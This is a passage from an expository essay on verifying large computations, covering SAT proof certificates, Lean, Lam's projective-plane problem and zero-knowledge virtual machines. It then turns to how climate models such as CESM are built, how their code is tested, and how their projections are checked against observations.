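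Szeider's tool removes that last gap by running a verified checker inside Lean. This produces a Lean theorem about exactly the formula that the checker refuted, and other Lean proofs can use that theorem. His largest completed example concerns a van der Waerden number. Every coloring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this holds. Tanbir Ahmed had computed this value in 2010 using 13.6 processor-years. Szeider turned 25.9 terabytes of certificates into a Lean theorem, with a Lean proof that the encoding is correct.

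The proof of Szeider's theorem is much smaller than the one for Schur number five, but Lean covers more of the steps from the problem to the answer. However, the checker runs as compiled code, and nobody has formally verified Lean's compiler. The hexagon result has a weaker link between the formula and the checker, but its checker, cake_lpr, is better because it has been formally verified down to machine code.

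| Problem | Certificates | Solving (processor-hours) | Checking (processor-hours) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | almost 200 TB | 35,000 | 16,000 | ordinary program, later a verified one |
| Schur number five, 2017 | over 2,000 TB, compressed | 123,000 | 316,000, including conversion | verified in ACL2 |
| Empty hexagon, 2024 rerun | 174 TB in a later rerun | 25,900, including checking | included | cake_lpr, verified |
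| Van der Waerden number, 2026 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 | verified in Lean, run as compiled code |

Szeider also passed all 174 terabytes of certificates for the empty hexagon through his tool, and none of them failed. But he does not claim to have proved the theorem, because an early version of the tool had combined the separate cases in Lean by recording their results as axioms that contradict one another. Fixing this would mean solving the whole problem again.

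Certificates are also spreading beyond SAT solvers. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) uses a solver for problems with whole-number variables to settle a case of Václav Chvátal's conjecture about overlapping sets. An earlier run solved the same case without producing a certificate, which would have exceeded a terabyte and been too large for the checker. The new run split the problem into 38 parts, and checking all their certificates took about 33 minutes.

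### Lam's problem: two searches without certificates

A projective plane is a system of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points, and the plane has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The smallest has order 2, with seven points and seven lines. Mathematicians knew which orders up to nine were possible, but they could not determine by theory whether there was a plane of order ten, which would have 111 points and 111 lines.

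In 1989, Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz finished a computer search for a projective plane of order 10 and found none. The hardest part had taken about 27 months on a VAX computer and three months on a Cray supercomputer. In 2011, D. J. Roy repeated that part with a separately written program and also found no plane, but neither search produced a certificate.

Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated the search with SAT solvers. One can write a plane of order ten as a table with 111 rows and 111 columns, with a 1 where a line contains a point and a 0 everywhere else. Like Lam's team, they filled in this table in stages. They began with a corner of six rows and 19 columns, which can be filled in 66 ways, not counting reorderings of rows and columns. All three searches produced this number. They ruled out 21 of these by other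 means. The next stage was to extend each of the remaining 45 by another 37 rows.

Here Lam's team had found 639,624 extensions, while Bright and colleagues found 639,075. The totals differ by only 549, less than a tenth of a percent, because larger differences in individual cases partly cancel. The counts differ in eight of the 45 cases, and in seven of them Lam's is too high. In one of these it is exactly twice the new count, 1,010 instead of 505. Counting the same extension twice wastes time but does no harm. In the remaining case, however, Lam's team had 5,958 extensions and the new search found 8,040. The 1989 search therefore appears to have missed more than 2,000 partial tables, any of which might have led to a projective plane.

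Roy's total matches neither of the others. Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the code and data of both earlier searches are gone.

The new search found no plane, so the 1989 answer still stands. But both earlier searches had reached that answer despite a counting error in at least one of them. As with the four-color programs, matching final answers were weak evidence, and comparing the counts at each stage would have revealed the error.

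The new certificates for the hardest part fill about 121 terabytes, and checking them took 33,000 processor-hours. Earlier papers had produced certificates for the easier parts. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), for example, produced about a terabyte of them for one part. But this is still not a fully formal proof. It relies on a 1974 theoretical result that determines which cases need checking, and on formally unverified scripts that write the formulas. An error in either could have left out a plane.

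### Proving that a program gave a certain output

The certificates so far are about mathematical statements. Cryptographers have developed another kind, which shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. It works for any program, including ones that don't search for anything. Blockchain companies use these certificates so that a network can accept the result of a long calculation without every computer repeating it.

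The usual tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or ZKVM. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, a ZKVM records a program's run as a table. Each row represents one clock cycle of a simple processor, and the columns show its registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on. The prover has to show that each row follows from the one before according to the processor's rules.

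For example, a program that doubles 5 three times would give the rows 5, 10, 20 and 40. If somebody changed the result to 42, at least one row would no longer be double the one before it. Checking a few rows at random would probably miss a single bad step among millions. The prover therefore turns the table into polynomials and the processor's rules into equations between them. These equations hold at every point if every step is right, but a single wrong step makes an equation fail at nearly every point, because two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a limited number of points. Checking a few random points will therefore almost certainly catch the error.

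The prover must run the whole program, but the checker needs only the proof, the claimed output, any public input and a short fingerprint that identifies the program. The checker can finish quickly even if the original run took days. The assurance is slightly different from that of a SAT certificate, which shows that a solution is impossible. A cryptographic proof shows that cheating would have required extraordinary luck or a way to break the cryptography.

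Making these proofs takes a lot of computation, and the amount rises with the number of clock cycles. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) measured 58 unoptimized test programs. On the RISC Zero system, execution took up to 158 seconds and proving up to 2,071 seconds, or about 13 times as long. At that rate, proving the 35,000-hour search for the Pythagorean triples would take about 455,000 hours. The true figure would probably be higher, because a program runs more slowly on a simulated processor than it does directly, though newer systems may have reduced the time needed.

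Even if a proof of this kind took no extra computing to produce, it would not show that the program was the right one to run. If Lam's team had attached one to their 1989 search, it would have shown that their program finished without finding a plane. The proof would have been valid even if the program had skipped 2,000 partial tables, because it would cover only whether the program ran as written. A SAT certificate for the same search would have been better evidence, since it does not depend on how the solver works. Running a certificate checker inside a ZKVM would combine the two, giving a short proof that the checker had accepted a very long certificate. But somebody would still have to check that the formula described a projective plane.

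## How a climate model is built and how its code is tested

Nobody can prove mathematically that a climate model describes the Earth's climate, even with a cryptographic proof that the model ran as written. Scientists test this mainly by comparing the model's results with the measured climate. But a good match means less if the code doesn't do what its developers intended, so climate scientists also test the code itself.

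### Simulated weather on a grid

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change over time. One such model is the Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. The version that Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) tested in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* divides the atmosphere into 48,602 columns, roughly 100 kilometers apart. Each column has 30 layers, so the atmosphere alone has about 1.5 million cells.

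Each cell has a temperature, a pressure, a humidity and a wind. The model uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how these change over a short time step, such as half an hour, and then repeats the calculation. If the air above one square meter of ground gains 100 watts more than it loses, it gains a net 180,000 joules in half an hour. That air weighs about 10,000 kilograms, and it takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by 1 °C, so the column warms by about 0.018 °C. Simulating a century takes about 1.75 million half-hour steps and more than 2.5 trillion cell updates.

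Separate components simulate the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land, and a program called the coupler passes heat, water and momentum between them. Modelers supply a starting state, the shape of the continents and the forcings, which are outside influences such as sunlight, volcanic dust and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A projection for 2100 therefore depends on a scenario for future emissions.

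A climate model produces decades of simulated weather. Climate is the statistics of weather, such as the average July temperature over 30 years or how often heavy rain falls. Nobody expects the model to get the weather on a particular day in 2070 right.

### Established physics and fitted formulas

The equations behind the calculation are not in doubt. The laws of motion and the conservation of energy are as well established as anything in science, and physicists have measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Solving the equations on a grid makes the results approximate.

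Many clouds are only about a kilometer across, so a cell 100 kilometers wide can't represent them individually. The model instead uses a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of processes smaller than a cell. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, notes that some parameterizations come from theory and others have support from measurements.

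A simple parameterization calculates the cloudy fraction C of a cell from its average relative humidity H:

$$C = \left(\frac{H - H_0}{1 - H_0}\right)^2.$$

Cloud forms where the air reaches 100 percent humidity, and a cell with a lower average can still contain patches that reach it. The threshold $H_0$ is the average humidity at which the first clouds appear. Nobody can derive its value from the laws of physics. The version of CESM that Baker and colleagues tested uses a threshold of this kind, 89.75 percent, for low clouds. Under the formula, a cell with 95 percent humidity is 26 percent cloudy with that threshold and 44 percent cloudy with a threshold of 85 percent.

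Modelers choose such values partly by tuning. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as adjusting uncertain parameters until the whole model agrees with chosen features of the observed climate. Modelers usually give priority to the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, and cloud parameters affect this balance most. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter on average. A one percent error is therefore 2.4 watts, more than half of the roughly 4 watts that doubling carbon dioxide adds.

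Tuning is hard to avoid, but it complicates any later comparison with observations, because a model's fit to the data used to tune it is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Tuning may also affect the model's climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Hourdin and colleagues recommend that modelers document their tuning more openly. A post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate suggests that most groups don't tune precisely to climate sensitivity or to 20th-century warming, but it also calls for more clarity about what they do.

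### Testing code without knowing the right answer

Scientists can rarely test a climate model by comparing its output with the correct output, and *Assessing climate model software quality* (Pipitone and Easterbrook, 2012) describes two reasons why. Usually nobody knows the correct output, which is why scientists built the model. The model's approximations also cause errors, which can make a programming mistake hard to detect. If the approximations alone can put the simulated rainfall off by 5 percent, a bug that changes it by 2 percent will not stand out.

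Programmers can get around this by testing parts of the code on simpler problems whose answers they know. Many calculations in a climate model need the slope of a quantity, such as how quickly the pressure changes from one place to the next. A program can estimate the slope of a function f at a point x from grid points on both sides, a distance h away:

$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}.$$

For $f(x) = x^3$ at x = 1, the true slope is 3 and this formula gives exactly $3 + h^2$. Halving the spacing therefore cuts the error to a quarter. Mathematicians call such a method second-order. A cruder method uses only x and the point to its right:

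| Spacing h | Estimate from both sides | Error | Estimate from one side | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 4.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 0.04 | 3.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.01 | 3.31 | 0.31 |

Suppose a programmer meant to use both sides but used one by mistake. The estimates would still approach 3 as the grid got finer, so the code might seem to work. But the error would only fall by about half each time, and that would reveal the mistake.

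This test works much less well for a complete climate model. No one has an exact solution to compare it with, and many parameterizations suit a particular cell size. With cells a kilometer wide, the model would begin to simulate large clouds directly, and the cloud formula would add their effects a second time. Halving the horizontal spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because the model then has four times as many columns and usually needs time steps half as long. Developers therefore check the numerical methods in the individual components.

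Programmers can test the whole model by checking that it conserves water and energy. If 3 kilograms of water vapor leave one cell, 3 kilograms must enter its neighbors or fall as rain. The total amounts of water and energy should change only by what enters and leaves the system, so a program can add them up at every step and report any discrepancy. This check would miss a bug that moves 4 kilograms instead of 3 from one cell to the next, because the total would still be right.

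### The same climate on a different computer

Programmers change a climate model all the time, and most changes, such as those that speed up the code, should not affect the simulated climate. The strictest test is to run the old and new versions from the same starting state and check whether the outputs match bit for bit. If they do, the change was harmless, at least for the model configuration tested.

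Harmless changes often fail this test because computers round their results. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 depends on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A new compiler or computer may change the order of millions of such additions.

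In a climate model, these tiny differences grow because weather is chaotic. According to Baker and colleagues, if two runs start with temperatures that differ by about one part in 100 trillion, within hours they differ by as much as the errors in the starting data of weather forecasts. The runs then have different weather, though their climates should be the same. NCAR used to check a new computer by simulating about 400 years on it and asking a senior climate scientist to judge whether the climate looked right.

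Baker and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test. They ran the accepted version of CESM 151 times for one simulated year, each time with a slightly different starting temperature. For every run they calculated the global yearly averages of 120 quantities, such as cloud cover and rainfall. The spread of each average across the runs shows how much it varies by chance.

Many of the quantities rise and fall together, so the test combines them into independent measures called principal components, which makes it more sensitive. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds. Each value might be within its normal range, but the combination would be very odd.

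To test a new version, a programmer runs it three times and looks at 50 of these components. In any run, two or three will usually fall outside their normal range by chance, so the new version fails only if at least three components are each outside their range in two or more of the three runs. A harmless change should fail about once in 200 tests.

Baker and colleagues tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five harmless changes, including switching compilers, all passed. They also changed 11 parameters that should affect the climate, and ten of those changes failed. For example, lowering the humidity threshold for low clouds from 89.75 to 85 percent put 44 of the 50 components out of range. The one parameter change that passed altered how strongly the model smooths out air currents. It probably affected extremes such as heavy rain, which hardly show up in global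 yearly averages.

The test has caught bugs. CESM once failed on a computer called Mira but passed on all the others, and investigators found that the model's energy balance was wrong. The cause was a mistake in the cloud code that mattered only on computers that, like Mira, store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Another time, 38 components failed with a new version of a compiler set to optimize aggressively. Finding the cause in such a large program would have taken a long time, so the team preferred to avoid that compiler.

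NCAR now uses the test regularly for new computers and software upgrades. The current version needs only nine time steps per run, or four and a half simulated hours. Price-Broncucia and colleagues have adapted it to another atmospheric model. The test doesn't suit every model component, because averaging over the globe hid the effect of some changes in an ocean model.

Passing the test means only that the new version behaves like the old one. If the old version has a bug, a new version with the same bug will pass. When two versions differ, the test doesn't show which is correct, and an improvement to the physics can fail just as a mistake can.

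### Counting the defects that people fixed

Another way to judge code is to count the defects that programmers have found in it. Pipitone and Easterbrook did this for three climate models from different centers, whose names they withheld, and for some well-known open-source programs. They searched the records of changes for words such as "bug" and "fix", and they separately counted the defects that people had formally reported and fixed. The table gives the typical number per 1,000 lines of code within six months of a release:

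| Program | Fixes in the code | Reported defects |
|---|---|---|
| Climate model C1 (ocean only) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model C2 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Climate model C3 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache web server | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK (scientific graphics) | 1.22 | 0.01 |

These numbers are low, as software engineers often regard about two defects per 1,000 lines as excellent. Pipitone and Easterbrook suggest that the models may be good because their programmers are also the scientists who use them and other modelers examine each change closely.

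But the number of known defects also depends on how hard people looked. The blog post *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, because the easiest way to have few known defects is not to look for them. Pipitone and Easterbrook acknowledge this problem, and add that modelers may ignore defects that don't affect the science and that the centers willing to take part may care more than most about their software.

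The figures for VTK support the skeptics. Its programmers fixed about 120 times as many defects as they had formally reported, so the number of reports depends mainly on how a team keeps its records. The counts of fixes are better evidence. They suggest that climate code is not unusually sloppy, but they can't show how many defects are left. Baker and colleagues cite the study as showing that climate software is better than other open-source software, but it doesn't support that claim.

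### Too large to read, with errors that cancel

By 2025, after more than 25 years of development, CESM had more than 2.5 million lines of code, up from about 1.5 million in 2015. Someone who studied 200 lines an hour would need about seven years of full-time work to read it all, and the code would have changed a great deal by then. Even a person who had done this could not follow the trillions of cell updates in a single run.

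O'Loughlin says that no individual on a development team fully knows how a modern climate model was designed, programmed, tuned and tested. *The strategy of model building in climate science* (2020) calls such models incomprehensible to the human modeler.

Reading every line would still not be enough, because errors in different parts can cancel out. Suppose clouds cover 60 percent of the Earth and reflect 50 percent of the sunlight that hits them, but in a model they cover 50 percent and reflect 60 percent. The model's clouds reflect the correct share of all sunlight, 30 percent, even though both figures are wrong. Correcting only the cloud cover raises that share to 36 percent, so the model looks worse even though one of its errors has been fixed.

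The errors may also stop canceling when the climate changes. If warming reduces the cloud cover by five percentage points, the real clouds will reflect 27.5 percent of sunlight and the model's clouds 27 percent, even though the two matched perfectly before the warming. About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square meter of the Earth on average, so the difference is 1.7 watts per square meter, more than 40 percent of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

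Something similar may have happened in a recent generation of models. The conference abstract *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) reports that several of them represented the present climate better than their predecessors but had climate sensitivities outside the range most scientists considered plausible. Tests suggested that their more realistic clouds were the likely cause. The abstract warns that changing the clouds again might bring the sensitivity back into that range only because something else in the model compensates.

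### Tracing a failure to one part

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to work out how much each part of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They call the parts "fuzzy" modules because the parts affect one another throughout a run and modelers develop each new part to work with the existing ones. Programmers also add makeshift fixes, or "kludges", that happen to improve the model at the time. Later parts depend on these fixes, so the fixes become hard to remove.

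Interactions between changes to a model make it hard to work out how much each change contributed to a result. Suppose a new cloud formula alone raises a model's climate sensitivity by 0.5 °C and a new formula for airborne particles alone raises it by 0.2 °C, but the two together raise it by 1 °C. The extra 0.3 °C comes from the combination, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two formulas.

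Modelers also test the modules separately, for example by running the ocean or the atmosphere alone and comparing it with known solutions or measurements. This catches many mistakes, but not those that appear only when the modules run together. When NCAR replaced the sea-ice module of CESM, the new module's developers had tested it on its own and did not expect it to change the climate. CESM then failed the statistical test on every computer, with about 20 of the test's components out of range. The team found several errors that the separate tests had not exposed, all in a mode that uses fixed ice cover.

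O'Loughlin replies that scientists do trace failures to particular parts. When new emissions data made CESM's surface temperatures too high, a team at NCAR ran the model nearly 300 times with different settings and identified the cloud components as the main cause. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 atmospheric models, some of which implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, so they repeated the calculation with the observed effect of clouds on radiation, and this corrected the direction.

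Lenhard and Winsberg base part of their case on large comparison projects, which were meant to explain why models disagreed but mostly left that work for later. O'Loughlin points out that these projects compared dozens of models that differed in many ways at once. A team working on a single model can change one thing at a time.

These cases show that "impossible" is too strong. A team can often find a change that removes a model's error without calculating exactly how much each part contributed to it. But the team may still struggle to tell whether the change corrected the faulty part or introduced a second error that cancels the first.

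## Testing climate models against observations

A climate model can pass every test of its code and still misrepresent the Earth, so scientists compare its results with measurements. But Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no such comparison can show a model to be true.

### Why a good match proves so little

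Oreskes and her coauthors use "verify" in a stricter sense than programmers do, to mean showing that something is true. They think this is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where the symbols mean only what people define them to mean. Models of nature are never closed, because nobody has all the data they need. A groundwater model, for example, depends on how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Geologists can measure this only where they drill, and drilling everywhere would change the rock.

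A good match with observations doesn't prove that a climate model is right. Suppose a man says he will stay home and work if it rains. If you find him at home working, you can't conclude that it is raining, because he may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, a wrong model can produce the right output, for example when two errors in how it represents clouds cancel. Often nobody can tell that errors have cancelled.

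Oreskes and colleagues support this point with the record of five groundwater models that had been fitted to past data. When hydrologists later checked the models' forecasts, none of the five had been accurate. Some failed because the modelers had misunderstood the system, and others because conditions changed in ways the modelers had not expected.

On this view, observations can only confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the matches, the more probable it is that the model's basic picture is sound. The argument is correct, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and her coauthors say, so it gives no special reason to distrust climate models.

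The philosopher Wendy Parker frames the question more usefully. *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (Parker 2017) proposes that scientists should test hypotheses about a model, such as that it is good enough for a particular use, instead of trying to confirm the model itself. This standard is called adequacy for purpose. A model might be good enough to estimate how much the whole Earth will warm by 2100 but useless for predicting whether spring rains will fail on a particular farm next century. Her later paper *Model Evaluation* develops the view, starting from the 1994 argument.

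Oreskes and her coauthors had already discussed a version of this idea. Engineers planning a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had asked only that their models be "adequate" for showing compliance with federal regulations. The 1994 paper objects that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The objection is fair, because people cannot learn from observations how much error they should accept. But once they have decided, observations can count for or against the claim that a model meets the standard. The harder problem is that people must use past observations to judge models whose purpose usually concerns the future.

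### Four kinds of test

Some comparisons tell us much more than others. The weakest is a match with the data that modelers used for tuning.

A hindcast is a model run for a past period, which scientists compare with observations from that period. It is a better test if the modelers did not use those observations to build the model. But climate modelers all know roughly how much the Earth warmed in the 20th century, and this can influence their choices even if they never tune the model to it directly. Oreskes and her coauthors describe how test data becomes tuning data in hydrology. Modelers fit a model to half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so they adjust it again, this time using both halves.

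A model is less likely to match a climate of the distant past by accident than a recent one. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than in preindustrial times. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran version 2 of CESM, the NCAR model, under these conditions. The simulated Earth was more than 11 °C colder than the preindustrial Earth, while most reconstructions give a difference of roughly 5 to 7 °C. The team traced the extra cooling to the model's new representation of clouds and concluded that the model was probably also too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

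Nobody measured temperatures 21,000 years ago, so scientists infer them from indirect evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells. These estimates are uncertain but still precise enough to rule out some models. A large assessment led by Sherwood (2020) found that past climates provide the strongest evidence against a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C. Combining all the evidence, it estimated a 66 percent probability that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C.

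The strongest test is a forecast that modelers publish before the event, since they cannot adjust the model to an outcome they don't know. But checking a climate forecast takes decades, and by then the model is obsolete. The results mostly test the physics that old and new models share, and provide little evidence about current code.

### A warmer surface under a colder stratosphere

One of the earliest forecasts came from a model far simpler than CESM. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated temperatures in a single column of air that represented the average atmosphere. They found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 2.3 °C and cool the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometers up.

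The predicted cooling of the stratosphere is the more telling test because it helps distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by a brighter Sun. Carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere traps heat rising from the ground, but in the thin air of the stratosphere, more carbon dioxide mainly makes the air radiate more heat to space. A brighter Sun should warm the stratosphere along with the surface.

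In 1967, before satellites could measure temperature trends in the stratosphere, Manabe and Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface and cool the stratosphere. Satellites and weather balloons have since measured that cooling. Ozone loss caused part of it, so the amount of cooling is not a clean test of their calculation. But a brighter Sun would have warmed the stratosphere as well as the surface, so the cooling rules out the Sun as the main cause of the warming below.

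### The forecast after Pinatubo

In June 1991 the volcano Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and threw sulfur into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. James Hansen's group at NASA quickly ran its climate model to predict the effect, assuming a haze nearly twice as thick as the one from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991, peak late in 1992 and outweigh the warming from an El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific.

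People understood at the time that the Pinatubo forecast was a real test. In June 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *\`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* pointed out that checking it would take only a year or two, while checking forecasts of man-made warming would take many years.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cooling | about 0.5 °C | up to 0.5 °C for some months |
| Coolest period | late 1992 | mid-1992 or late 1992 (accounts differ) |
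| 1993 | slow warming | gradual recovery |
| Summers inside the continents | noticeably cool | cool in 1992 and 1993 |

The forecast of half a degree comes from a news item in Science, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by D. E. Parker, Wilson and colleagues, is the source for the observed cooling and places it in mid-1992. Discover (1994) puts the coolest point late in the year and reports the cool summers. *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume on the eruption, gives a slightly smaller cooling of perhaps 0.4 °C over large parts of the Earth.

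The model did worse on the northern winters. The eruption changed the winds, which warmed the continents in both of the following winters, and Parker and colleagues found that the model did not fully reproduce this. It was right about the global average but partly wrong about where the changes happened, which is typical of climate models.

The Pinatubo eruption also let scientists test how models handle water vapor. Cooler air holds less water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, so the drying should strengthen the cooling. In 2002, Brian Soden and colleagues switched off this effect in a model and found that the model then cooled less than the Earth had. The same effect strengthens warming when carbon dioxide heats the air, and it accounts for a large part of the warming that models predict.

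But the haze from an eruption clears within a few years, too soon for the deep ocean to react much, so a model may get the two years after an eruption right and still be too sensitive over a century. Hansen's 1988 model is a likely example. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, it had a sensitivity of 4.2 °C, which is above the range that Sherwood's assessment considers most likely.

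### What Hansen projected in 1988

Hansen presented that model's results to the US Senate in 1988, and people have argued about them ever since. Because he could not know how much greenhouse gas people would emit, he ran three scenarios. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions. He called scenario B perhaps the most plausible. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts that kept total forcing roughly constant after 2000.

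RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* compares the warming from 1984 to 2017:

| | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33 °C |
| Scenario B | 0.28 °C |
| Scenario C | 0.16 °C |
| Observed | 0.19 or 0.21 °C, depending on the data set |

The Earth warmed less than in Hansen's Scenario B and more than in his Scenario C. Critics conclude that the model predicted too much warming. Its defenders answer that emissions did not follow Scenario B either. The air contained less methane and fewer chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that destroy ozone, than Hansen had assumed. Both statements are true, so judging the model requires separating its physics from its assumptions about human emissions.

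### Separating the physics from the emissions

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They ask how much a model warmed for each unit of forcing, and whether the Earth did the same. Their measure is the implied transient climate response:

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

Here ΔT is the warming over a period, ΔF is the change in man-made forcing over the same period, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square meter. If the Earth warmed by 0.2 °C per decade while forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square meter per decade, the implied response would be 3.7 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 1.85 °C. This response is lower than the climate sensitivity because the ocean takes centuries to warm fully.

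For Scenario B, the paper reports that the model warmed about 54 percent more than the Earth between 1988 and 2017, while its forcing grew 27 percent faster. Since $F_{2\times}$ is the same for both, it cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{\text{TCR of the model}}{\text{TCR of the Earth}} \approx \frac{1.54}{1.27} \approx 1.21.$$

The model responded about 21 percent too strongly, and the rest of the excess came from the emissions. Part of the 21 percent comes from a mismatch in the temperatures being compared. The models' trends use air temperature everywhere, but the observations use water temperature at sea, which has warmed more slowly. Hausfather and his coauthors say that this raises the models' trends by about 7 percent. Correcting for it would leave an excess of roughly 13 percent, well within the uncertainty.

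### Seventeen projections

Hausfather and his coauthors looked for every projection published since 1970 that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They found 14 in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with observations from the years after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest, and called it consistent if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

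Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on warming alone. Four had predicted too much warming, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, and three too little. Fourteen were consistent on the implied response, which takes forcing into account. Five projections that had failed on warming alone passed this second test, and one that had passed failed it.

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 model was too sensitive, but he had also underestimated the forcing, and the two errors canceled. Gavin Schmidt, a coauthor of the paper, points this out in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Several other models of the 1970s had a milder form of the same problem. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Oreskes and her coauthors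 had warned about this kind of cancellation. Scientists could detect it here because they could measure the forcing separately from the temperature.

The two other failures were a 1971 model by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider and Hansen's Scenario C. The 1971 model was far too insensitive because it left out some stratospheric and water vapor effects. Scenario C came from the same program as Scenarios A and B, which passed. It failed because the measure, warming per unit of forcing, is reliable only when warming keeps pace with forcing. If forcing stops growing, the ocean keeps warming for years, so the ratio looks too high.

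This is an impressive record, especially for the 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades. But "14 of 17" slightly overstates it, because the projections were not all independent. Three came from Hansen's 1988 model, and many early models took their sensitivity from Manabe's calculations. The paper also gives each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 for both warming and the implied response, so correcting for forcing did not bring the projections closer to the observations on average. The correction improved some projections and worsened others, and it widened the error bars because nobody knows precisely how fast the real forcing grew.

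In a blog post, the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) argues that the observed warming from 1988 to 2017 is inflated because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early years. After removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, he gets 0.15 °C per decade instead of 0.20, which is significantly less than in Scenario B.

The point about timing is valid, but his correction looks too large. As he describes it, he fitted the temperatures to only a volcanic series and an El Niño series and kept the remainder. The volcanic cooling was strong at the start of the period and weak later, so without a separate term for steady warming, the fit can wrongly attribute some of the warming to recovery from Pinatubo. Skeptical Science reports a smaller correction for 1988 to 2010, which lowers the warming trend from 0.20 to 0.18 °C per decade.

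McKitrick's other objection is statistical. Man-made forcing drifts upward without returning to a fixed trend, while temperature, by his tests, does return to one. Fitting one such series to the other can make the result look much more precise than it is. He instead compares year-to-year changes, and his ranges for the climate's response are so wide that they include zero. As he admits, this throws away much of the information, because year-to-year changes are mostly weather. His result suggests that a few decades of data can't settle how strongly the climate responds without other evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the models were wrong.

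### Where the models miss

All of these projections concern one number, the average surface temperature of the Earth. Models do worse on where the warming happens.

From about 1980 into the 2010s, the eastern tropical Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean around Antarctica cooled slightly or hardly warmed. Most models simulate warming in both regions over that period. Models have long predicted that the Southern Ocean would warm slowly, because cold water keeps rising there from the deep ocean, but few runs show it cooling for so long.

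The mismatch also weakens the evidence from the global average. Cool water in these regions favors low clouds, which reflect sunlight, so the observed pattern has probably slowed global warming. If the pattern fades, warming could speed up. A model that matches the global trend without the pattern may therefore be matching it for the wrong reason. The rate of warming since 1970 is also a weaker guide to eventual warming than it seems.

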